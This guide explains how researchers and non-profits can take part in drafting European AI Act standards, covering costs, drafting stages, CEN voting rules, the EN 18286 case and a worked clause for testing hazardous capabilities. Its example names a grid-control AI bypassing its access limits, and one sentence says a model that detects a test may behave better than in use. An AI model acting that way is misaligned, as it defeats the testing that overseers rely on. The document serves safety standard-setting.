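Other non-profits cannot rely on these grants, but the European Commission says it has also funded specific projects to help civil society and small firms take part. Private foundations are another source of funding, and some have supported ANEC's work on AI standards.

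The best-known source of funding for individuals is the StandICT.eu fellowship programme. Its calls open for limited periods, so applicants should check that one is open before relying on the money. Applicants already active in a working group will probably have a stronger application than those only planning to join.

### A one-year budget

The example below is for a self-employed researcher who lives in Germany, joins DIN and works on the robustness standard in WG 4. Only the DIN fee is a published price. The five-day meeting is modelled on the one in London on the quality management standard. Everything else is assumed, including fares of €300 per trip, €150 a night for hotels and €40 a day for meals.

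| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN membership | 2025 rate for a sole trader | 0 | €309 |
| Learning the rules and reading existing drafts | Once, at the start | 20 | €0 |
| Working group calls | 22 calls of two hours | 44 | €0 |
| Preparation and drafting | Three hours per call | 66 | €0 |
| German mirror committee | Six online meetings, five hours each with preparation | 30 | €0 |
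| Meeting to resolve comments | Five days in another European city | 40 | €1,290 |
| One plenary | Three days in another European city | 24 | €910 |
| Standards that the draft refers to | A few purchases | 0 | €400 |
| **Total** | | **224** | **€2,909** |

This comes to about five hours a week over 45 weeks. If the researcher could otherwise earn €60 an hour, the time is worth €13,440 and the whole year costs about €16,300. The time accounts for 82% of this total and the membership fee for 2%. Lower fees would help people who have no budget, but being paid for the time would help anyone who has to earn a living far more.

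Attending everything online would save €2,200, or about 13% of the total, but would probably reduce the researcher's influence during the comment-resolution week, when people settle many disagreements over coffee. If there is money for only one trip, that week is a better choice than the plenary.

The work could easily take more than five hours a week. Reading the 1,300 comments on the committee draft on risk management would take 65 hours at three minutes each, and an editor or project leader would have to read them all. An ordinary expert can concentrate on a few clauses, which in the first year is the only realistic way to stay within five hours a week.

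A second year would cost slightly less, because the researcher already knows the rules and has copies of the standards. It would probably also achieve more. A newcomer may need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, so a funder who pays for only one year may be paying mostly for training.

### Choosing a route

**An independent researcher** should join the mirror committee in their country of residence and, if their expertise suits work on robustness, ask to be nominated to WG 4. A part-time university post can reduce the cost, since DIN charges university staff nothing. It helps to contact one of the working group's convenors before applying, because a national committee can more easily nominate someone the group has asked for. A researcher with less than about two hours a week should wait for the robustness enquiry and send a few precise comments. Outside Europe, the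 equivalent routes are the national body that belongs to SC 42 or the MLCommons working group.

**A small non-profit** should also start with a national committee, even if it hopes to become a liaison later. Joining a committee gives it a say in the country's vote, which a liaison never has, and doesn't require partners in three other countries. In Germany, an organisation with up to ten staff would pay €400 for one expert in two committees. The non-profit should send the same person for at least two years, because rotating representatives would waste most of what each one learns.

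Liaison status becomes attractive once several non-profits want to work together. One could handle the application and drafting while the others stay on their national committees and support the proposals there. Multinationals already work through several delegations, on a much larger scale, and the non-profits should be open about copying this method. If the main concern is harm to consumers, working with ANEC is quicker than building such a network.

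**A safety employee at a developer** can usually cover the fees and travel easily, and should join through the national standards body of the country where they work. The employer's expectations are harder to deal with, because DIN asks the company to authorise its expert, while CEN and CENELEC expect working group experts to serve in a personal capacity. Before accepting a nomination, the employee should get the company's written agreement that they may support a requirement that would cost it money, or at least stay silent when they disagree with its position. Otherwise, they may end up arguing against tests they would recommend at work.

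If the company already has people on several national committees, adding another person achieves little and will strengthen the suspicion that the company is repeating the same views through different committees. The employee could do more good by giving those colleagues technical advice, or by joining the US project on frontier risks, where knowledge from inside a developer is harder to replace. ETSI is the better choice for someone who protects model weights, if the company is already a member.

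## The stages at which a draft can be changed

People who join a project at the start can help decide what the standard covers, but by the final vote the only decision left is whether to approve it. The table shows the stages under the rules CEN and CENELEC have used since January 2026, and includes an early Commission review that applies to the AI Act standards.

| Stage | Who decides | What a participant can still influence | How people miss the chance |
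|---|---|---|---|
| New work item | National bodies and the Technical Board | Subject, scope and type of document | They treat the scope as a formality |
| Working drafts | Working group experts | Everything within the scope | They miss a short deadline for objections |
| Commission review | The Commission, then the working group | The parts the Commission wants redrafted | They assume the text is settled |
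| Public enquiry | National bodies | Their country's comments and vote | They check only the European deadline |
| Comment resolution | Working group and JTC 21 | Individual requirements | They don't contest the editor's answer |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Their country's yes or no | They save a technical objection for this stage |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Nothing in the text | It is already too late |
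| Revision | JTC 21 and national bodies | Everything again | They don't resubmit old comments |

### Starting a project

National standards bodies, technical committees, the Commission and European trade, professional or scientific organisations can all propose a new standard. At least five national bodies must commit to taking part. If the Commission has requested the standard, the national bodies adopt the project by the same weighted vote they later use to approve the text. For other projects in a joint committee such as JTC 21, a simple majority is enough. A proposal on frontier models would therefore need less support to start than a requested standard.

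However, such a project probably cannot start now. ETUC reported that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board postponed all proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have completed their public enquiries, and a working group must also resolve the comments before taking on new work. The enquiries on accuracy and robustness have not begun, so the pause presumably still applies in December 2026. A participant could use the time to write a proposal and find five countries willing to work on it.

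A standard's scope deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a working group can reject a good idea solely for being out of scope. The scope can still change later. According to ETUC, JTC 21 was still approving a revised scope for the risk management standard after the working group had finished the draft.

Once a project starts, national bodies must not publish conflicting standards without the Technical Board's permission. A participant who loses an argument in JTC 21 therefore can't turn to DIN or AFNOR for a stricter national standard on the same subject.

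### Working drafts and consensus

While the experts are drafting, they can change the structure, the definitions, and which clauses are requirements and which are only guidance. In each round, the editor circulates a draft, the experts comment, and the editor sends out a revised version with an answer to each comment. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it.

The deadlines for these requests can be very short. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers came out in December 2025. According to ETUC, requests were due by 4 January and the group reviewed them on 7 and 9 January, so an expert away for two weeks over Christmas could have missed the round. For accuracy and robustness, requests were due on 27 January and the review started the next day.

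Full committee meetings have longer notice periods, with documents due four weeks in advance, but working groups can set their own. JTC 21 has also set strict time limits for resolving comments, as ETUC reported from the Copenhagen plenary. A new expert should ask for the calendar on the first day and find a colleague who can cover absences.

The group needs consensus before the draft can move on. EN 45020, the standard from which CEN and CENELEC take their basic vocabulary, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The group must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity, although the rules require every effort to reach unanimity.

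The chair of JTC 21 decides, in consultation with the secretary, whether a draft is ready for a vote, and must judge whether any sustained opposition remains. If consensus is impossible, the national bodies can decide by majority, and the committee records the opposition.

A single expert therefore has no veto. But the chair has to decide which issues are substantial and which interests are important. If a draft has no test for very long conversations, an objection to that will carry more weight when experts from several countries, and perhaps ANEC, submit it in writing and give the same reason. If someone objects once and then stays silent, that does not count as sustained opposition.

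### Review by the Commission

In November 2025 the European Commission confirmed that it would check every requested AI standard before the public enquiry, as well as after publication.

For example, the Commission identified improvements that the draft on cybersecurity needed before it could give companies a presumption of conformity. In response, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, which ETUC said the team hoped to finish before Christmas.

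Such a review reopens a text that the experts may have thought was finished. A participant whose proposal the group turned down can raise it again if it helps address one of the Commission's points. The rewrite happens quickly, though, so the participant needs to have the wording ready.

### The public enquiry

During the 12-week enquiry, each national body comments and votes on the draft. A body that votes no must give reasons. A mirror committee has the most power over the text at this stage because its comments come with a vote, unlike the opinions of the Annex III organisations.

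While the ballot is open, committees may not discuss the draft in official meetings, and nobody may circulate positions through the official IT tools. CEN and CENELEC added this clause to the rules in January 2026. It does not cover private conversations, so a company with staff on six national committees can still coordinate more easily than an independent researcher who knows only the German committee. Anyone who will need support from other countries should get to know experts from those countries during drafting.

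Members of the public also have to watch the national dates. ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the European deadline, but a national consultation can also come too late. The European enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft on quality management closed on 22 January 2026. DIN published the German edition on 20 February and took public comments until 20 April. The German public was therefore commenting on a text that the working group was already revising, and could at best influence Germany's vote on the next version.

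The German enquiry on risk management opened two months after the Finnish one closed, so it may have had the same problem. People in Germany who want to change a first edition should join the mirror committee, because DIN receives the draft when the European enquiry opens.

### Resolving the comments

JTC 21 must decide what to do about every comment. It can leave this work to the working group but has to approve the results.

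National bodies often contradict one another. Pouget and colleagues explain that the experts then look for a compromise, reject one side's comments and risk a later "no" vote from that country, or drop the disputed material.

A clause on frontier risks could easily be dropped this way if some countries think it is too weak and others want it removed. Its supporters should have a fallback ready, such as keeping one short requirement and moving the disputed detail to an informative annex.

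If a draft fails its enquiry, the committee revises it and then either sends it to a formal vote or holds a second and final enquiry. If the second enquiry shows that the countries cannot agree, the committee should abandon the project or consider publishing the text as another type of document, such as a technical specification, which cannot become a harmonised standard.

### The formal vote

Under the January 2026 rules, national bodies have eight weeks for the formal vote, with no extensions. They cannot vote yes on condition that a clause changes. CEN and CENELEC correct only obvious editorial errors and keep all other comments for the next review. In exceptional cases the Technical Board can approve a limited technical change to prevent a deficient standard.

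At this stage, a participant can only try to persuade the national committee to vote yes or no. Rejecting a standard over one weak clause also delays its good clauses, so a no vote makes sense only if the standard would do more harm than having none for another year.

### How CEN counts the votes

JTC 21's drafts follow the voting rules of whichever organisation leads the project. EN 18286 went to the members of CEN, where a draft passes if it meets two conditions:

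- At least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour.
- The countries in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of all countries that vote.

To approve a draft at either the enquiry or the formal vote, CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes cast and 71% of the weighted votes, and abstentions do not count. The weights range from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany.

If the Commission has requested the standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the EU countries, Iceland and Norway. A draft that passes the EEA count is adopted even if it fails the full count. A draft that fails both is rejected.

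If a draft fails only the EEA count, the result is "pending". Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the committee should discuss the matter within two weeks, and the matter then goes to the Technical Board within two more weeks. If the board does not reach consensus, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

The examples below use the populations listed in the current rules. They assume that all 34 members vote and that every country not named votes yes.

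| Countries voting no | EEA members in favour (countries / population) | All members in favour (countries / population) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 93% / 66.7% | 94% / 75.8% | Adopted |
| Germany, France, Austria | 90% / 64.7% | 91% / 74.3% | Pending: too little of the EEA population |
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain | 86% / 43.0% | 88% / 58.6% | Rejected |
| The 14 smallest EEA countries | 52% / 90.5% | 59% / 93.1% | Pending: too few EEA countries |

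In the second example, Germany (83.5 million people), France (68.5 million) and Austria (9.2 million) together have 161.2 million of the EEA members' 456.2 million people, or 35.3%. The other 26 of the 29 countries voted yes, but they have only 64.7% of the population, just under the threshold. If the Technical Board then reaches no consensus, the same three countries can block the draft again in the final weighted vote.

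Abstentions make a draft easier to block. Germany and France cannot block one if everyone else votes yes. But if Poland abstains, their share of the voting EEA population rises from 33% to 36%, and the draft fails the EEA count.

The number of countries matters too. Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's towards the 55% threshold, so the 14 smallest EEA members can together prevent a draft from passing the EEA count, even though they have only 9% of the population. A small national committee may also be much easier to persuade.

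The British vote has almost no effect on a requested standard. It cannot block a draft that the EEA members approve, and if they reject a draft, it can at most send it back for discussion. A participant in the UK can still do useful work as a drafting expert.

### Citation and later revision

After the formal vote, participants can no longer change the text, and the European Commission decides whether to cite the standard. Before it cited six standards on digital product passports in July 2026, the Commission assessed them together with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally after citation.

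JTC 21 must review each standard at least every five years and can start sooner. It then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard. Even a change to a single clause needs the same procedure as the original text, including an enquiry and a vote, unless it only corrects an error. Participants should therefore keep their rejected and postponed comments and the editor's reasons, and resubmit the comments when a revision begins.

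### How EN 18286 failed and then passed

On 14 October 2025, WG 2 agreed unanimously on its draft of the quality management standard. CEN's *prEN 18286* shows that the draft went to enquiry on 30 October. When the enquiry closed on 22 January, the draft had failed on both the number of countries supporting it and the population they represent.

ETUC did not report which countries voted no, or why. If all 29 EEA members voted, at least 14 must have voted against, so the opposition went beyond a few large countries.

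The working group's unanimity was a poor predictor of the result, because its experts can agree on a text that their national committees dislike. Many committee members do not take part in drafting, and some may have first read the whole text during the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's draft also referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights, but the public could not read that standard because it was still a working draft.

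The editor prepared answers to the 1,288 comments by February, and experts met in London from 2 to 6 March to examine the requests for reconsideration. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes per comment, so the group can have discussed only a small share of the comments properly. The editor's answers will have decided most of the rest.

The formal vote closed on 11 June, and this time the standard was approved. If the vote lasted the required eight weeks, it opened around 16 April, which left about six weeks after London to finish the text. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The working group had agreed on the first version exactly a year earlier.

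The scope statement shows two changes between the draft and the final text:

- **Improvement.** The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The scope that CEN-CENELEC published no longer mentions improvement.
- **High-risk systems.** A new sentence says that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, and that it is not specific to any sector.

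The new sentence brings the standard closer to Article 17, which applies only to high-risk systems. It also makes the standard slightly less suitable for a frontier developer that wanted to use it voluntarily. The reason for dropping improvement is not public. The drafters may have wanted to ask for no more than the Act does. The draft also had a separate clause on improvement, which may have survived.

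The draft contained clauses on environmental sustainability and the supply chain, and an annex on consulting people whose rights a system could affect. Nobody seems to have published a comparison showing what happened to them. Anyone could make one by buying both texts; DIN's edition of the draft cost from €149.80. This would be a good exercise for a newcomer because it would show which kinds of requirement remain after a difficult enquiry.

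The failed vote probably helped the people who had commented. If the draft had passed, JTC 21 could have published it without a formal vote and left their comments for the next edition.

### The acceleration decision of October 2025

The Technical Board allowed this shortcut at its meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025, as part of a package that also gave six delayed drafts to a small group of active experts. The package was meant to make the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

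The ordinary rules let a committee skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry only if it has accepted no technical changes. The October measures let JTC 21 skip the vote without dealing with the comments first.

ETUC did not report the arguments of the experts who objected to the board's decisions. But an expert outside the small group clearly loses influence, because the structure of a text is already hard to change by the time the whole working group sees it.

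Skipping the formal vote was meant to save time, but it also gives countries a reason to vote no at the enquiry on drafts they mostly support. If a national body likes a draft but wants one important safety test added, it can no longer vote yes, ask for the test in a comment, and expect the working group to consider it for this edition. It has to vote no and hope that enough other countries do the same.

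CEN-CENELEC defends the package as exceptional and temporary. It says it consulted the Annex III organisations and its institutional partners, and that the small group only helps to consolidate the drafts. Working groups can still comment before each enquiry, and the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. CEN-CENELEC also cites broad participation in the committee and the urgent demand for standards.

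The public still has 12 weeks to comment during the enquiry, so the time saved comes from the period afterwards. For EN 18286, 20 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote, and the working group used part of that time to deal with the comments. Companies waiting for the standard would welcome saving those weeks, but a safety requirement that missed the first edition would need a new enquiry and a new citation. Judging by EN 18286, this would take about a year from the day the working group agreed on the new text.

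The package has mostly missed its target. As of December 2026, EN 18286 is the only requested standard that has been cited, and WG 2 had already agreed on its draft by the first day of the board's meeting. The measures may still have helped, since the other drafts might have taken even longer without them.

Direct publication will also become the default for all European standards after a positive enquiry from the first quarter of 2027, under CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. This procedure protects commenters better than the October measures do, because the committee must first consider all comments, and any technical change it accepts leads to a formal vote. But the committee has only six weeks to choose another route, and if it does not respond, the standard goes to publication.

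Other changes, due in the last quarter of 2026, will cut the formal vote from eight weeks to four and give national bodies four weeks to prepare before each enquiry. Each change applies to drafts that reach the relevant stage after it takes effect, so all of them will probably cover the robustness standard.

It is less clear whether JTC 21 will handle comments on that draft under the new general rule or the October 2025 exception. A participant should ask the convenor of WG 4 before the enquiry opens. Under the exception, a test missing from the enquiry draft will probably be missing from the first edition too, unless the draft fails.

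## Writing and defending a safety requirement

Whenever a draft is open to change, experts propose changes in written comments. A good idea can fail because nobody supplied exact wording for it, or because the Commission cannot accept the committee's wording.

### The comment form

CEN's *Use of the Commenting Form* describes a Word table with one row for each comment. The invented example below would have providers repeat their tests when a supplier changes the underlying model.

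| Column | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Member body | Country code, or the name of a liaison organisation | DE |
| Line number | Line of the draft | The last line of the clause |
| Clause | The number only | 8.2 |
| Paragraph, figure or table | The exact place in the clause | Last paragraph |
| Type of comment | "ge" (general), "te" (technical) or "ed" (editorial) | te |
| Comment | The reason for the change | A supplier can change a general-purpose model after the provider has tested the system. The test results may then no longer apply. |
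| Proposed change | The new wording | Add: "The test plan shall list the model changes after which the provider shall repeat the tests." |
| Secretariat observations | Nothing; the committee records its decision here | |

The country code, clause, type and comment are compulsory. The proposed change is optional, but without one the editor has to invent the wording. An editor with more than a thousand comments to answer will probably find it easier to reject the comment.

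Software combines the comment tables from all countries, so CEN forbids commenters from merging cells, changing column widths or typing anything in the last column, even a space.

Whether a comment is editorial or technical depends on its effect. Austrian Standards' filled-in *Template for comments and secretariat observations* (2024) labels the correction of a misspelt word as editorial. Replacing "should" with "shall" also changes only one word, but the comment is technical because the change creates an obligation.

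### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that users must meet. "Should" recommends one of several possibilities, and "may" gives permission. prEN 18228, the risk management standard, replaces "may" with "can" in definitions taken from the AI Act. The Act uses "may" there to mean that something is possible, which a reader of standards could mistake for permission.

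A safety measure worded with "should" is a recommendation and does little for legal compliance. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by staff of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. It also warns against too many requirements, especially abstract ones.

Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German occupational safety body KAN, point out that a judge might expect a company to have known and followed even non-binding text. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it isn't. A safety-focused participant may prefer to keep it as a recommendation, since one that could matter in court after an accident is better than nothing, though companies may oppose it for the same reason.

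### The Commission's checklist

The Commission will assess the AI standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Its consultants already use the checklist for standards under other laws. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission describes these criteria:

- **Clear wording.** The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because they are subjective.
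- **Reproducible tests.** Tests must be appropriate and repeatable, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- **No reinterpretation of the law.** The standard must be coherent with EU law and must not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. A clause that copies Article 9 is useless to a provider who wants to know how to comply with Article 9.
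- **Requirements on the product.** They should concern its design and properties, not the provider's competence or resources. "The system shall reject commands from unauthorised users" meets this criterion, but "the provider shall employ three security engineers" does not.

Drafters have to complete the checklist themselves. The CEN-CENELEC Management Centre rejects a draft harmonised standard that arrives without it.

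The last criterion is the hardest for frontier safety requirements to meet. Many safety researchers want outsiders to test a model before its release, but CEN-CENELEC tells drafters not to require conformity assessment, whether by the provider, a customer or a third party. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), an earlier and more detailed procedure, also says that standards should not define who performs tests. A clause requiring independent testers would therefore probably fail in a harmonised standard.

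The criterion has exceptions, because the AI Act itself requires providers to have management systems. Under the 2016 procedure, such requirements are acceptable if the Commission has requested them. The procedure has no exception for staff competence, yet prEN 18228 has a clause on it. The Commission could accept that clause as part of the risk management system it asked for, but a participant shouldn't rely on the clause as a precedent.

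A single bad clause can keep a whole standard from being cited. Under the 2016 procedure, the Commission should normally refuse to cite a standard that claims to cover a legal requirement but clearly does not satisfy it. In justified cases, it can instead cite the standard with a notice that excludes the presumption of conformity for that requirement.

### What the February 2025 review found wanting

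JTC 21 sent six drafts to the Commission in February 2025. About a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed them using the same checklist. By April the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of every draft except the one on bias, according to ETUC.

The European Commission reports three main problems, without giving examples:

- how detailed the technical requirements were
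- how the standards fitted together
- the structure and scope of the standards

The first problem was probably that requirements were too vague. In a brief a few months earlier, the Joint Research Centre had asked drafters to define "in clear and explicit terms" the criteria that providers must follow. It wanted rules for choosing metrics and thresholds, and for showing that the choice was suitable, but did not expect a fixed metric or threshold for every system.

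The second problem arises easily when several groups work on related subjects. For example, the groups on risk management and cybersecurity held a joint meeting to discuss where and how to deal with cybersecurity risks. Someone who proposes a test for hidden instructions in documents should first find out which group is responsible for it, because otherwise each group may assume that the other will cover it.

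### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit Article 17

The European Commission concluded that the international standard for AI management systems could not cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and their overall objective.

International standards define risk in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, on medical devices, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants, a company using the ISO 31000 definition could record this mainly as a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Under ISO 14971, the harm to the applicants is itself the risk, even if none of them complains.

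prEN 18228 uses probability and severity of harm, and its scope states that it is not for managing risks faced by organisations. A proposal about a developer's reputation or commercial losses would therefore be out of scope.

Although the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, the JRC brief says some of its technical and organisational clauses are relevant and that the new standard could refer to them. A participant can borrow a good clause from an unsuitable standard, but must check whose risk the clause addresses.

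### Translating safety frameworks into standards language

Frontier developers already publish rules for dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks, which are company policies that specify when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford memo (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards.

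The table adds the corresponding clauses of prEN 18228 to the memo's comparison. The match is approximate because the memo's recommendations are for future standards on frontier AI.

| Developers' term | Risk management term | Clause in prEN 18228 | What frameworks often leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Risk criteria | 4.4 | Why the threshold is there, and how it relates to likelihood and severity |
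| List of frontier risks | Result of risk identification | 6.2 | A process for finding risks that are not on the list |
| Model evaluation | Part of risk analysis | 6.3 and 8 | What a test score means for real-world risk |
| Comparison with the threshold | Risk evaluation | 7 | What evidence counts, and what happens if it is insufficient |
| Mitigations or safeguards | Risk treatment, or "risk control" in the draft | 9 | Why these measures are suitable, and the plan for applying them |
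| Risk left after safeguards | Residual risk | 9.3 and 10 | How the company weighs it against the benefits |

"Evaluation" is the word most likely to cause confusion. Developers use it to mean a test of what the model can do, but in a standard, risk evaluation is the later step of comparing the estimated risk with the criteria. A comment that asks for "evaluations before release" could end up in the wrong clause, so "testing" is a safer word.

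Renaming a safety framework's thresholds is also not enough, because a committee will want to know how likely and how severe the harm is at each level. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, whereas safety frameworks usually describe a scenario to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a framework's levels are comparable across risks. Level 4 for biological weapons, for example, may represent a very different risk from level 4 for automated AI research.

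The frameworks also contain practices that general standards rarely include. Microsoft looks for early indicators of a dangerous capability and tests more deeply if it finds them. Google gives models tools and other aids during testing, because users will do the same. These practices are good candidates for new clauses because they are specific and developers already use them.

The memo relies mainly on published frameworks, so it may miss better reasons that a company has for its thresholds but hasn't disclosed. Some of its authors also write standards and have an interest in showing that standards can help. But readers can easily check its main criticism, that the frameworks rarely connect test results to likelihood and severity, against the frameworks themselves.

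### A worked clause: testing for a dangerous capability

Suppose a company builds a system on a frontier model to help operators control an electricity grid, and the system can send commands to equipment. One dangerous capability would be bypassing its access limits to send a command that nobody authorised. A safety-focused participant wants providers to test for such capabilities before they sell a system.

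All three versions below are illustrative and do not come from any standard. The first is how a safety researcher might write the clause:

> **Illustrative version 1.** Before release, providers should have qualified independent experts carry out sufficient red-teaming to ensure that the model has no dangerous capabilities, as required by Article 9 of the AI Act.

Almost every phrase causes a problem:

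| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "should" | It is only a recommendation. |
| "qualified independent experts" | It specifies who performs the tests and how competent they must be. |
| "sufficient" | It is subjective. |
| "ensure that the model has no" | No provider can comply, because testing cannot prove that a capability is absent. |
| "dangerous capabilities" | Without a definition, two providers could test for entirely different things. |
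| "release", "model" | The Act's high-risk rules concern AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service. |
| "as required by Article 9" | Requirements in a standard must not refer to legal acts. An annex shows which articles they support. |

The second version is shorter and firmer:

> **Illustrative version 2.** The provider shall test the AI system for hazardous capabilities before placing it on the market, using at least 500 prompts, and shall record the results.

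An auditor can count the prompts, but a system that sent an unauthorised command in all 500 tests would still comply with the requirement. The 2016 procedure lists giving a method but not the result to achieve as a typical deficiency in standards. The number 500 is also arbitrary, and a second laboratory could not repeat the test without knowing the prompts, the settings and the version of the system. The rest mostly repeats Article 9 of the Act, which already requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

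The third version uses the terms and structure of prEN 18228. A hazardous situation is, roughly, one in which people are exposed to a possible source of harm.

> **Illustrative version 3. Testing for hazardous capabilities**
>
> *Hazardous capability:* ability of an AI system to produce an output or take an action that can lead to a hazardous situation.
>
> **1.** For each hazardous capability identified under 6.2.3, the test plan shall specify, before testing starts:
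>
> a) the risk scenario in which the capability can lead to harm;
>
> b) the test tasks, which shall cover each relevant misuse identified under 6.2.2, and the observable result that counts as a failure;
>
> c) the versions of the AI system and of any underlying general-purpose AI model, and the settings, tools and access rights used;
>
> d) the number of attempts, each in a new session with a task drawn at random;
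>
> e) the maximum failure rate, and how it follows from the risk acceptability criteria in 4.4.
>
> **2.** The AI system shall have a failure rate no higher than the maximum in e) when its risk control measures are active. A test demonstrates this if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate is no higher than that maximum.
>
> **3.** All attempts on the same version shall count towards the result, and the test report shall include them.
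>
> **4.** After a change to any item in c), the provider shall repeat the test or show by analysis that the change does not increase the failure rate.

A test task could instruct the grid system to switch off a line outside its access rights. The system fails if its command reaches the control equipment.

The confidence limit in paragraph 2 prevents a provider from passing a short test by luck. Suppose the maximum failure rate is 1%. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would get through 299 attempts without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). A provider therefore needs at least 299 attempts with no failures. If one attempt fails, the provider needs at least 473 in total. For a maximum failure rate of 0.1%, it needs at least 2,995 attempts with no failures.

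A test this short would often fail good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would pass the 299-attempt test only about 22% of the time, and two laboratories could easily reach different verdicts on it. The provider would do better to plan a longer test, which the clause allows.

Paragraph 3 stops a provider from running many short tests and reporting only the best. A system slightly worse than the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 separate tests.

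Version 3 probably meets the four criteria. It defines its main term and what counts as a failure, and it gives a second laboratory the information to repeat the test. The clause uses the Act's concepts without citing or interpreting any article, and the annex can link it to the testing requirements in Article 9. Paragraph 2 specifies a property of the system, and nothing in the clause depends on the size or qualifications of the provider's staff.

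The most serious objection is that the provider chooses the maximum failure rate. CEN-CENELEC warns drafters against letting users of a standard decide on the specification. The participant could answer that prEN 18228 leaves acceptable risk levels to providers throughout, and that a grid controller and an exam-scoring tool need different limits. The clause also makes the provider derive the limit from criteria it has already set. If these arguments don't persuade the Commission, the drafters could add a fixed maximum for scenarios in which people could die. They would need evidence for the number, and would probably spend months arguing about it.

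The clause also has weaknesses as a safety measure. The statistics apply only to attempts like those in the test, so the choice of tasks will often matter more than the number of attempts. A skilled attacker may find a method that none of the tasks covers, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it does in use.

It also gives up independent testing. A participant who considers this essential could pursue it through the Code of Practice instead. In a harmonised standard, a requirement to describe the testers in test reports would have a better chance of being accepted than a minimum level of expertise for testers.

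### Allies, editors and concessions

Even a well-drafted clause needs support in the working group. The risk management standard shows two ways of gaining influence.

SaferAI's James Gealy co-leads the project, so he can help plan the text from the start and hears objections early. He still cannot keep a clause that the national bodies reject. No public source attributes particular wording to him.

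The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" without saying whether it includes deliberate misuse. The draft standard prEN 18228 adds a note to the definition saying that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Without the note, a provider could argue that it need not consider criminals. But a reviewer could see the note as an interpretation of the law, so safety-focused participants should be ready to defend it, for instance by pointing out that criminal behaviour can be just as foreseeable as carelessness.

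ETUC took part mainly by submitting comments. The committee held internal ballots on the risk management and quality management drafts in June 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June to review both drafts and prepare a single set of comments, which it sent to WG 2. ETUC wanted the standards to reflect workers' needs and include strong safeguards.

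If allies agree on their comments first, they avoid contradicting one another and giving the editor a reason to choose neither proposal. There is no public record of which of ETUC's comments the working group accepted, so the method is sensible, but this case doesn't show whether it worked.

Writing a paper together, as with the Oxford memo, is another way to build support. Its 23 authors include Gealy, Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, the JTC 21 convenor Enrico Panai, and people from MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada. They agreed on shared terms outside any committee. If one of them later proposes a clause based on the memo, several people in European and international standards work will already understand it.

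The negotiations are mostly confidential, so few compromises are documented. One is JTC 21's decision to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, which gave both sides something. The risk management draft may contain a similar compromise. Its requirements concern harm to people, while an informative annex deals with ISO 31000. The annex gives some help to companies that already use ISO 31000 without changing the requirements.

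A participant should decide before the meeting what to give up. In version 3 of the worked clause, the essential parts are setting the limit before testing and counting every attempt. Without them, a provider could choose a limit that its system has already met, or report only its best result. The 95% confidence level is less important. Accepting 90% would reduce the minimum number of attempts for a 1% limit from 299 to 230.

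Small firms would probably object to the cost, which matters because their representative, SBS, convenes WG 2. The participant could offer to let these firms reuse a model supplier's test results if they analyse how their own system differs. This concession has a precedent in ISO 14971, which has a similar rule for medical devices. The concession would also give suppliers a reason to share their results.

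### Common failures and their signs

Several of these failures come from the 2016 procedure, and the others follow from the comment form and the drafting guidance.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A concern without a proposal | The "proposed change" column is empty. | Write the sentence you want in the standard. |
| An impossible duty | The clause says "ensure", "all" or "no". | Set a limit that a test can check. |
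| No basis in the law | Nobody can name the article that the clause supports. | Move it to a separate clause or another document. |
| One company's method | The text uses a developer's own safety levels, or only one product could meet it. | Describe the result that any method must achieve. |
| A decision passed on | The clause refers to another standard, which only tells the provider to assess the risk. | Put the specification in the clause itself. |
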